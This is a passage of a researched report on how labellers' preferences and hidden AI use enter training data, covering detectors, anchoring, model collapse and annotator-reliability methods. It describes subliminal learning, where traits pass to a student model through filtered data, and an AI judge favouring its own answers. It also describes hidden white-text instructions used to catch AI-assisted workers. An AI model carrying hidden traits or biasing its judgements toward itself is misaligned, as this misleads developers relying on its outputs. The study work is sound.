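Another document tells the people who review contractors' work not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because "They are not reliable." It also bars reviewers from using AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work rather than one clue, and must not tell the contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. According to Cox, reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. A contractor can therefore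 lose a job over a reviewer's impression of their style without learning what gave that impression.

Even without AI, labellers do not always judge responses carefully. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

### When the tool suggests the label

Some labelling tools show workers a model's label and ask them to confirm or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the labels. Crowd workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". One group saw no suggestions. Two groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, and one of these groups also saw a note that the suggestions came from AI. Another group saw the suggestions already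 highlighted in the tool. Five people in each group read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, they chose 81 to 87%, and the note about AI did not prevent the rise. All five workers chose GPT-4's label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the tool had highlighted it. The suggestions did not save time, since workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions reported understanding the task better, but they did no better on its check questions.

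If a developer tests a model against labels made by people who saw its suggestions, its score rises even though the model hasn't changed. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. The findings about the community also changed, as people who worked alone found four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccination decision on data, while those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

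Psychologists call this pull towards the first plausible answer anchoring. But 20 labels are hard to keep in mind, and some suggestions may have reminded people of labels they would otherwise have missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels to tell these effects apart. They did run a version with suggestions from Llama. If suggestions mainly help people notice what is in the text, people who saw Llama's suggestions should choose similar labels to people who saw GPT-4's. If people mainly copy, the two groups' labels should differ wherever the models' suggestions differ.

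Labels copied from a model look better than they are. Suppose, for example, that 60% of careful readers would answer yes to a question about an ambiguous text, and the model's suggested answer is yes. Each labeller either accepts the suggestion without thinking or judges the text independently.

| Chance of accepting without thinking | Labels that are "yes" | Agreement between two labellers | Independent judgements among five labels |
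|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 52% | 5 |
| 50% | 80% | 68% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 92% | 85% | 1 |

In the bottom row, the developer pays five people and gets, on average, one person's judgement, but the high agreement makes the labels look reliable. The labels also hold almost no record of how much people disagree. A developer can limit the damage by having people choose a label before they see the model's, or by keeping a random sample that people label without seeing the model's labels.

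Secret AI use has the same effect, except that the developer doesn't know which labels to distrust. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the follow-up study on Prolific, found that summaries that seemed to be AI-written were much more alike than the others. They also kept more of the abstracts' key terms (40% against 31%), so they might pass a quality check more easily than honest work. AI answers can also leave out things that people would have said. In Xu and Malkin's survey on how drone operators should handle people's data, 30% of the apparently human answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers, even though the latter were longer and covered more themes. Similarly, if labellers ask a chatbot which of two responses is better, the developer records AI feedback as human preference data.

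### Who gets mistaken for a machine

Early detectors were especially likely to mistake the work of writers with a limited English vocabulary for AI text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives the exact figures for the TOEFL essays: on average, the detectors attributed 61% of them to AI, all seven flagged 18 of them, and at least one flagged 89.

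The 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, which means that a language model could easily predict their words. Vocabulary seems to have been part of the cause. When ChatGPT replaced the words in the TOEFL essays with ones a native speaker might choose, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so using AI could have made the writers look more human. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

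Newer detectors do better on text that people wrote without AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, when only the label "AI" counts as a positive result. Pangram's rate was much higher when the label "mixed" counted too. Light editing with AI is a bigger problem. In tests on published abstracts, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of lightly edited texts and GPTZero 38 to 49%. Yet more than 96% of the AI rewrites escaped both detectors after a further step to make them sound human. Detectors may therefore flag a labeller who used AI only to translate or tidy their own answer, but miss one who disguised a wholly AI-generated answer.

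Kenyan writers can come under suspicion for a different reason, their formal style. Olang describes being taken for ChatGPT because of his balanced sentences, semicolons and dashes. The TOEFL result does not show that a detector would flag such prose, because those essays stood out for their plain vocabulary. A human reviewer might be more likely to flag it, since an experienced writer who uses dashes and works quickly shows two of the signs in Cox's report. But Olang's is one writer's account and does not involve a labelling job, and there seems to be no published test of detectors or reviewers on the work of African labellers.

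The share of accusations that are false depends on how common AI use is. Suppose a check catches 90% of AI-assisted submissions and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are AI-assisted, the check will flag 90 assisted submissions and 198 unassisted ones, so about two thirds of the accusations will be false. If 84% are AI-assisted, as in the Mechanical Turk survey, fewer than one accusation in 200 will be false. The check might wrongly flag 10% of unassisted submissions from a group whose English resembles a chatbot's. If 1% of that group's submissions were AI-assisted, more than nine in ten accusations against it would be false.

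Nobody appears to have measured how often labellers lose work because someone wrongly suspects them of using AI. In the closest evidence, from Sehgal and colleagues, researchers on Prolific paid for 99.7% of the submissions made without AI help, so at most 0.3% can have been wrongly rejected for suspected AI use. They also paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that broke a clear rule against AI and had a payment decision. But researchers can pay for an answer and still discard it. The figures also don't cover companies like Mercor, where a suspicion can end a contract.

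Suspicion may also change how honest people write. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), participants edited news articles to make them sound more human and less like AI, each starting from the previous person's version. The vocabulary became steadily less varied. Labellers who fear being accused of using AI might simplify their writing in the same way, and monitoring would then leave its own trace in the data.

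### Which safeguards work

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports the best test of warnings and technical barriers, an experiment in which 720 people summarised abstracts. With no safeguards, an estimated 27.6% of the summaries involved AI. The estimate fell to 15.9% when the instructions directly asked people not to use AI and the abstract appeared as an image, so they could not copy its text. Asking people to use their "own words" made little or no difference. However, people who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, perhaps because they became wary of reusing its phrases.

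Xu and Malkin also tried directly asking people on Prolific not to use AI. Suspected AI use fell from four people in 50 to none, although chance alone would produce a difference that large about 12% of the time. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning may also give people the idea of using AI.

Blocking paste reduced AI use in the 720-person experiment too. Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, compared with 84% without the block. With paste blocked, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and about 14% had no keystroke records, possibly because they had tampered with the survey's code. Blocking paste also removes one of the clearest signs of AI use, so a developer who wants to know how much of a dataset is affected may do better to allow pasting and record it.

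The evidence for timing checks is weak, although 28 of the 44 researchers had treated speed as a warning sign. Suspected AI users in the drone survey typically took about ten minutes and the others about six, a difference that could be due to chance. In the 720-person experiment, people who admitted using AI were 22% faster, but the difference was not reliable when the task blocked pasting or showed the text as an image. Prolific warns researchers that simple checks of typing speed wrongly flag fast typists and people who work from notes. A full keystroke log is stronger evidence because it can show that nobody typed the submitted text into the form, but it can't distinguish a chatbot's answer from one the worker drafted in another program.

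In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that different checks catch different people. They hid an instruction in white text that a person would not see but a program might follow. Sixteen participants followed it, but only two had a suspicious score on a standard bot test. A few others passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

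Supervised work is harder to cheat on. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions and spoken answers, and one researcher in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house team with random checks. Neither source compares supervised and unsupervised workers, so we don't know how much supervision reduces AI use. Supervision also costs more and intrudes on workers' privacy.

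Asking people afterwards whether they used AI misses most of those who did. In the 720-person experiment, strict criteria such as pasted AI text identified 31 people as AI users, and only 11 of them admitted it. None of Xu and Malkin's participants on Prolific admitted using AI, although they were told that their answer would not affect their pay.

Disclosure may work better where some AI use is allowed. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, about half of the 120 researchers who answered a question about labellers using AI could accept it in some situations, most often for editing and grammar. Allowing those uses would meet a common need, since Stanford GSB reports that crowd workers used AI mainly to help express their thoughts. If a labelling tool saved both the worker's draft and the edited version, the developer could train on either and would know which words came from a model.

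Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking workers across many studies, because a few people account for most of the AI use. Without the 21 heaviest users, the rate of AI use in their data would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. Checking across studies should work well with evidence such as paste records, which will only occasionally flag an honest worker by mistake. It would be risky with judgements of style, because someone who naturally writes like a chatbot will look suspicious every time.

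## What becomes of human traces when models make the next dataset

A worker who pastes a chatbot's answer into a labelling tool mixes model text into human data one item at a time. Developers deliberately do the same on a much larger scale when they have a post-trained model write demonstrations for a new one, use a model instead of people to judge responses, or train base models on web pages that chatbots helped to write. A labeller's preference can pass to a new model in any of these ways, but not at the same strength.

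The invented labellers chose the formal reply in 52.5% of equally good pairs. Preference training on their choices at β = 0.1 raised the model's share of formal replies from 50% to 73%. The developer's next use of the model determines what happens to this 23-point increase.

### When a model writes the examples

Suppose the developer has this model write 100,000 replies and fine-tunes a new model on them. About 73,000 of the replies will be formal, and a new model that imitates them well will write formally about 73% of the time. Copying therefore preserves the amplified preference, although no labeller judged the new model's replies. If half the examples come from another model that writes formally only half the time, the share of formal replies drops to about 62%.

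Many developers generate text at a low temperature, which makes a model favour its likeliest words even more. If a model uses "purchase" rather than "buy" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares the odds and raises the share to 88%. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that low temperatures also remove rare wording from the generated text that becomes the next training set.

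Some experiments show bias growing as it passes through generated examples. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 write biographies of people in six professions, using prompts that introduced gender bias. They then fine-tuned the same model on mixtures of these and real biographies, with 5 to 50% of the data biased. The model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's, whatever the type or amount of bias. In a test of hiring recommendations over several rounds, the bias grew and eventually worsened results for the majority group too.

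The researchers had asked for most of this bias, so that part was not a labeller's trace. But they also tried a prompt without gender cues, and it led to the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. A model can evidently pass on a bias that nobody requested, but the experiment cannot show whether it came from labellers or from the base model's training text.

### Traits that survive filtering

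Work on subliminal learning suggests that a developer who dislikes "delve" may not get rid of it by deleting every example that contains it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) credits the discovery of subliminal learning to Cloud and colleagues, who first published it in 2025. In the 2025 experiments, a "teacher" model that preferred a certain animal continued sequences of numbers. The researchers kept only the numbers and trained a "student" model on them, and the student came to prefer the same animal.

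The effect largely required the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain why mathematically. Giving a model a preference moves its parameters in some direction. A student with the same starting parameters, trained to reproduce the teacher's output, tends to move in a similar direction even if the output is unrelated to that preference. The signal may sit in very few places in the output. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that transfer depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

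Tang and colleagues tested the condition on small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which come in versions with different random starting parameters or different training text. They counted a transfer only when a student's preference was stronger than every control student's. The table shows how often transfer occurred and, when it did, the median percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal.

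| Teacher and student | Pythia, share of runs | Pythia, increase | OLMo, share of runs | OLMo, increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same start, different text or text order | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different start, same text or text order | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared start, but it is much stronger between copies of one model. The medians in the table leave out runs with no clear transfer, so the typical effect between different models is smaller than those figures. In Pythia, the strongest transfers between different models tended to follow very long training, which damaged the students' general language ability.

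Tests on larger models mostly agree:

- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that was told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student in a few per cent.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.
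- For *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model with extra training in counting letters, and it answered ordinary, unrelated instructions. A student with the same base went from about 27% to 59.8% on a counting test. A student from the Nemotron family gained nothing.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same background instruction as the training, but in 12.9% without that instruction, compared with 8.9% before training. Transfer disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters, though Tang and colleagues found it in a small Pythia model under full training.

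A student model from any family can usually pick up labellers' traces by imitation, because traces such as formal phrasing are visible in the examples. Subliminal learning, a hidden channel, becomes relevant when the developer filters out the visible signs and then trains a new version of the same base model on what remains. Using a different base model may not prevent the transfer. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences crossed model families through filtered prose. They also had students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a method developers increasingly use, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

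Researchers had implanted all of these traits, and a fondness for owls is much simpler than a taste for formal English. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different but related one, so a developer who tests only for the original could miss it.

### Over several generations

No published study appears to have followed an identified labeller trait across several generations of models. The closest evidence concerns an implanted preference for owls. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to name the owl whenever someone asked it to choose an animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences generated by the owl-trained model. That copy generated the sequences used to train the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations.

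Across three such chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first generation and to 21.1% by the tenth. After the first generation, it fell by an average of only about 10% of its value per generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the background instruction used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls too, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction of the trait.

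Vo and colleagues picked the starting teachers for two of the three chains because most of those teachers' output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers. Hardly any of its data passed the filter, and the trait disappeared.

Vo and colleagues also describe a study by Roe and colleagues, who let the trait show in the text. Across seven traits, the trait faded or held steady in most runs. In the rare runs where it grew, the model's writing deteriorated. Gender bias grew in Li and colleagues' experiment, so repetition does not have one predictable effect. The effect probably depends largely on whether each round includes selection or only copying, and on whether the next model starts from a fresh base or from its predecessor.

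### When a model judges the replies

A reward model trained on labellers' choices applies their preferences to replies they never saw, so those preferences can persist long after the labellers have left. It also has biases that don't come from the labellers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines what reward models retain from their earlier training as language models.

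In one experiment, ten public reward models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama scored words about achievement and independence higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models gave higher scores to words about relationships. In an earlier test of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Llama gave its top score to "Freedom" and the one built on Gemma to "Love". The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

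Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, though Qwen still differed from the other two. Another team's reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team had used a method that may preserve more of the original model. A reward model's scores therefore reflect both the labellers' choices and the base model, and the base model has more influence when the developer has less preference data.

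Many developers skip the reward model and ask a chatbot which response is better. This replaces the labellers' preferences with the chatbot's, except where post-training had already taught the chatbot the same preferences. Its choices may also depend on the source of the responses. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings on a set of difficult prompts. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than the other judges did, while others rated theirs much higher.

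A model acting as a judge may prefer its own answers partly because they are familiar to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that connects this self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. It also points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Tasks with checkable answers can separate these explanations, but formality and warmth can't be checked in this way. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which covers open-ended tasks, treats response style and post-training data as two possible causes.

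*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that AI judges prefer models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model it was derived from or that was derived from it, or from another model in its family. If a developer uses one model to write training examples and a closely related model to grade the result, the grades may rise because the trained model has picked up habits that the other two share.

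A model judge could make the formal replies much more common. Suppose a judge that writes formally picks the formal reply in 60% of equally good pairs (an invented figure), where the labellers picked it in 52.5%. At β = 0.1, training on the judge's choices would multiply the odds of a formal reply by about 58, compared with 2.7 for training on the labellers' choices. A model that started with 50% formal replies would end up with 98%. Nobody seems to have measured how far a model judge exaggerates a preference that researchers had already measured in the labellers.

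### When AI text reaches the next base model

The web is the slowest of the three routes and gives developers the least control over the source. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. That share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

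A model wrote or revised 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text. Both percentages include pages that a model only revised, so AI text makes up a smaller proportion of words than of pages.

Passing through web text dilutes any one group's preferences. As a high estimate, suppose that the chatbot with 73% formal replies wrote 24% of web pages in full, and that the rest of the web is formal half of the time. A base model trained on this web would write formally about 56% of the time, keeping about a quarter of the chatbot's original excess over 50%. But the developer then trains that base model on preferences again. If the new labellers share the old ones' taste, the share of formal replies rises to 77%, compared with 73% the first time.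 If they have no preference, it stays at about 56%.

Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to have a growing influence on the style of later ones, but they measured web pages, not models. The evidence from base models is thin. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that developers of newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained them on other models' output, and uses an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as a relatively clean example. If base models have already picked up chatbot habits, comparing them with post-trained models will understate how much post-training has contributed to those habits over the years. In Juzek and Ward's test, however, the Llama 3.2 base model hardly ever used words like "nuanced", so little of that vocabulary had reached it through the web by 2024.

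### How a rare habit disappears

Labellers' common habits pass readily into model-generated datasets, but rare ones can disappear. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described a broader process they called model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose variety and accuracy. Unusual cases disappear first, and later models produce a narrow range of text that has little in common with the original data.

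Chance alone can start the loss of rare human traces. Suppose 2 of 1,000 demonstrations open with a proverb because a few labellers learned to write that way at school. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 new demonstrations, which replace the old ones. On average, 2 of them will open with a proverb, but the probability that none will is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If none do, the next model's training data contains no examples of the habit, and no later model can recover it. If one or three do, the next round starts from that number instead.

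| Generations | Chance that the proverbs have disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 71% |

A habit found in 73% of the demonstrations would typically shift by only 1.4 percentage points per generation, so it would not disappear within ten generations. Repeated training on generated text therefore tends to preserve habits that most labellers shared and lose those that only a few had. Real models also learn imperfectly, and sampling at low temperatures makes rare openings even rarer.

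Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, each time on text generated by the previous version, and its predictions of real text became worse. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, its predictions worsened only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not normally throw away their old data. They trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories. The models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories when they replaced the old stories with each generation's new ones, but did as well as the first generation or better when they added the new stories to the old.

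Their mathematical analysis of a simpler, linear model explains the difference. If data are replaced, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten units. If data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and round *i* adds only about 1/*i*² units:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65. In the proverb example, accumulation keeps the two original proverbs in the training data permanently. After ten generations they would still be at least 2 of 11,000 demonstrations, although a model may rarely reproduce something so uncommon.

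The experiments provide only limited evidence that human traces survive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories used as "real" data, so that data contained no direct human writing. In a separate test with photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. A labeller's unusual habit is more like these minor details than the major features, so it may disappear too.

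Much of the later debate is about how to define model collapse. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Schaeffer had also worked on the accumulation study. He and his colleagues argue that the catastrophic versions of collapse rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model could fail that test even if its errors stay bounded.

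Keeping the old data does not always prevent models from getting worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can do worse than one trained on the real data alone, because generated text comes to outweigh the original. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persisted even when real and generated data were mixed. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026) summarises the conditions for stability as a good first model, enough retained real data, and suitable growth in the size of the training set. Accumulation avoids collapse only under further mathematical assumptions. The 2024 warning that collapse is inevitable holds for models trained only on their own output, which few developers intend to build.

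### What fresh human data can restore

Developers can also add new human data in each round. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that image-style generative models stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh, meaning newly sampled from exactly the same source as the original data. But a developer who hires new labellers is sampling from different people.

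The effect of new people can be worked out for the formal replies. If a fraction *f* of each round's examples comes from labellers who write formally with probability *h*, and the rest comes from the previous model, the share *s* changes like this:

next *s* = *f* × *h* + (1 − *f*) × *s*

The distance between *s* and *h* shrinks to 1 − *f* times its previous value each time. The table starts from 73% and uses 20% fresh data, with imitation only and no preference training.

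| Generation | New labellers formal 50% of the time | New labellers formal 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 68% | 64% |
| 5 | 58% | 44% |
| 10 | 52% | 35% |

The old labellers' preference fades in both columns. In the left one, the model returns to the balance it had before any preference training. In the right one, it moves past that balance and takes on the new group's informality. Fresh data move the model towards the style of the people who wrote them, so they restore the original balance only if the new writers resemble the original ones.

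If proverbs have disappeared from the data and the new labellers never use them, no amount of fresh data from those labellers will bring them back. If the new labellers use proverbs in 2 of 1,000 replies, a batch of 200 fresh examples has about a 33% chance of containing at least one. A developer who wants proverbs back soon would have to recruit people who use them, or return to the old data.

Christian and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether new preferences override inherited ones, and its results were mixed: some gaps closed and others did not. One of their datasets was Skywork, whose labels are only partly human. No experiment seems to have compared fresh data from the original labellers with fresh data from a different group, a comparison needed to distinguish recovery from replacement.

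Keeping the old human data also preserves its artifacts. If "not" signals contradiction in an inference dataset, models will keep learning that shortcut for as long as the dataset stays in the training mixture. Some of the new human data a developer buys may also be chatbot output that labellers submitted as their own, which would add to the inherited habits the data was meant to correct.

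## Finding labellers' preferences in a dataset

A developer has to know which preferences its old human data contain before it can decide whether to keep, correct or replace them. Partial-input tests and the experiments by Geva and colleagues detect habits in what labellers write. Ratings and choices contain no writing, so an auditor has to look at who chose what and how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones. What an auditor can find depends largely on what the developer recorded when the data were collected.

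### The records an audit needs

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail in published labels. Most datasets give one combined label per item, usually the majority label. Some give the share of votes for each label. Others give every vote with an anonymous code for the person who cast it, and a few also describe the labellers' backgrounds.

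The 52.5% win rate for formal replies could come from a slight preference shared by all labellers or a strong preference held by a few. We can tell which if the dataset includes a code for each labeller, but not from vote shares alone. Suppose each person makes 40 such choices. If everyone has a slight preference, most people will choose the formal reply about 21 times. If only a few have a strong preference, 5% of labellers will choose it all 40 times and the others about 20 times.

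| Record | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| A code for each labeller that stays the same across tasks | Find out whether a lean comes from many people or a few |
| Items that several labellers judged | Tell a severe labeller from one who received worse items |
| Every version of the instructions, with dates | Tell a change in the rules from a change in taste |
| Time spent on each item, and its place in the session | Look for haste and for drift during long sessions |
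| The layout of the tool, any suggestions it showed, and known AI use | Separate people's judgements from a model's |
| Background information that labellers agreed to give | Compare groups |

Later analysis can rarely make up for a missing record. If one worker marked 30% of comments as offensive and another marked 10%, and they labelled none of the same comments, the difference could come from the workers or from the comments. Assigning comments at random makes the workers easier to compare, but only if the batches are large.

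Published documentation mostly describes the labelling project as a whole. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) asks dataset creators which platform they used, how they communicated with labellers and what they paid. The audit checklist in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) covers whether a paper reports how it screened workers, whether several people labelled the same items, and how well they agreed. This information helps an auditor interpret the labels, but it doesn't show who gave which label.

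Prabhakaran and colleagues examined three datasets that had kept individual labels, which are needed to measure how often each labeller agrees with the majority. In one, where people marked comments for disgust, 27 of the 82 labellers had a chance-corrected agreement score below 0.3 with the majority label. In another, on positive and negative sentiment, agreement with the majority averaged 0.42 for White labellers and 0.37 for Black labellers. That gap is about a fifth of the typical spread within each group, and the differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant. The majority label therefore represented many labellers poorly, mostly for reasons other than race, gender or politics.

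Keeping such records puts labellers' privacy at risk. A permanent code links everything a person has labelled, and a rare combination of age, ethnicity and education can identify someone without a name. Written explanations can reveal even more. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) studied redacted interviews in which scientists described their research. Of 24 interviews that mentioned published work, AI agents with web search traced six to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Most labellers reveal less than a scientist describing a research project, but a lawyer who justifies a rating by describing an old case might be easy to identify.

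*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels usually carries little risk if labellers are identified by random codes and are only loosely linked to institutions or timestamps. Loose timestamps need not harm an audit much, because the order of the items and the seconds spent on each are more useful than the date and hour. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgements about faces, includes its labellers' age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity, with their consent, but replaces their platform identifiers with random ones. Developers may also be able to ask less sensitive questions, since *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that answers about online preferences were very useful for predicting people's ratings.

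### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If a dataset has a code for each labeller and some items were labelled by more than one person, a developer can estimate how accurate each labeller is even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method to do this with errors in patient records. It relies on accurate people agreeing with each other more often than inaccurate people do.

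A simple case shows why this works. Suppose labellers answer yes-or-no questions, make independent errors, and are as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no. If labeller *i* is right with probability *a*ᵢ, then for any two labellers:

share of agreements − share of disagreements = (2*a*ᵢ − 1)(2*a*ⱼ − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If we multiply the two figures that involve A and divide by the third, B and C cancel out, leaving (2*a*_A − 1)² = 0.64. So 2*a*_A − 1 is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. From the other figures, we get 80% for B and 70% for C.

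The full Dawid-Skene method estimates each labeller's error rates separately for each category, so it can also show that a labeller leans towards one answer. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each labeller gives each label to items in each category. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item, then repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

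In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) give an example in which the method overturns a majority vote. The example has two categories, which we can call offensive (20% of comments) and harmless (80%).

| Labeller | Calls an offensive comment offensive | Calls a harmless comment offensive | Label for this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Offensive |
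| B | 65% | 30% | Offensive |
| C | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

For each category, we multiply its share of all comments by the probability that the labellers would give these three labels:

offensive: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

harmless: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives an 11% probability that the comment is offensive, although two of the three labellers said it was. The probability is low partly because most comments are harmless. But even if offensive and harmless comments were equally common, it would be only 34%, because A and B call so many harmless comments offensive that their labels are weak evidence.

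Dawid-Skene improves most on majority voting when some labellers are very bad. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested both methods on simulated labellers, two of whom were adversarial. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene scored 0.944 and majority voting scored 0.873. When mediocre labellers replaced the adversarial ones, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

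It also needs enough labels from each person. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested six models of this kind on four datasets. In one dataset, from an online game, the typical player had labelled 13 items and the most active player 3,395. Thirteen labels are too few to estimate someone's error rates well, so some of the models pull each person's estimate towards the average of all labellers, more strongly when that person has given few labels. Models that accounted for differences between labellers generally did better, although those that estimated each person separately could fit chance patterns in the labels.

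### When most labellers share a bias

All of these estimates assume that people are usually right, which the labels alone cannot confirm. In the example with agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same rates as 90%, 80% and 70%. We choose the higher set only because of that assumption. *Snorkel* (2017), a system for combining unreliable labels, has a mathematical guarantee on its error rate that requires the average accuracy to be above one half. Passonneau and Carpenter likewise warn that if too many labellers are adversarial, the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies".

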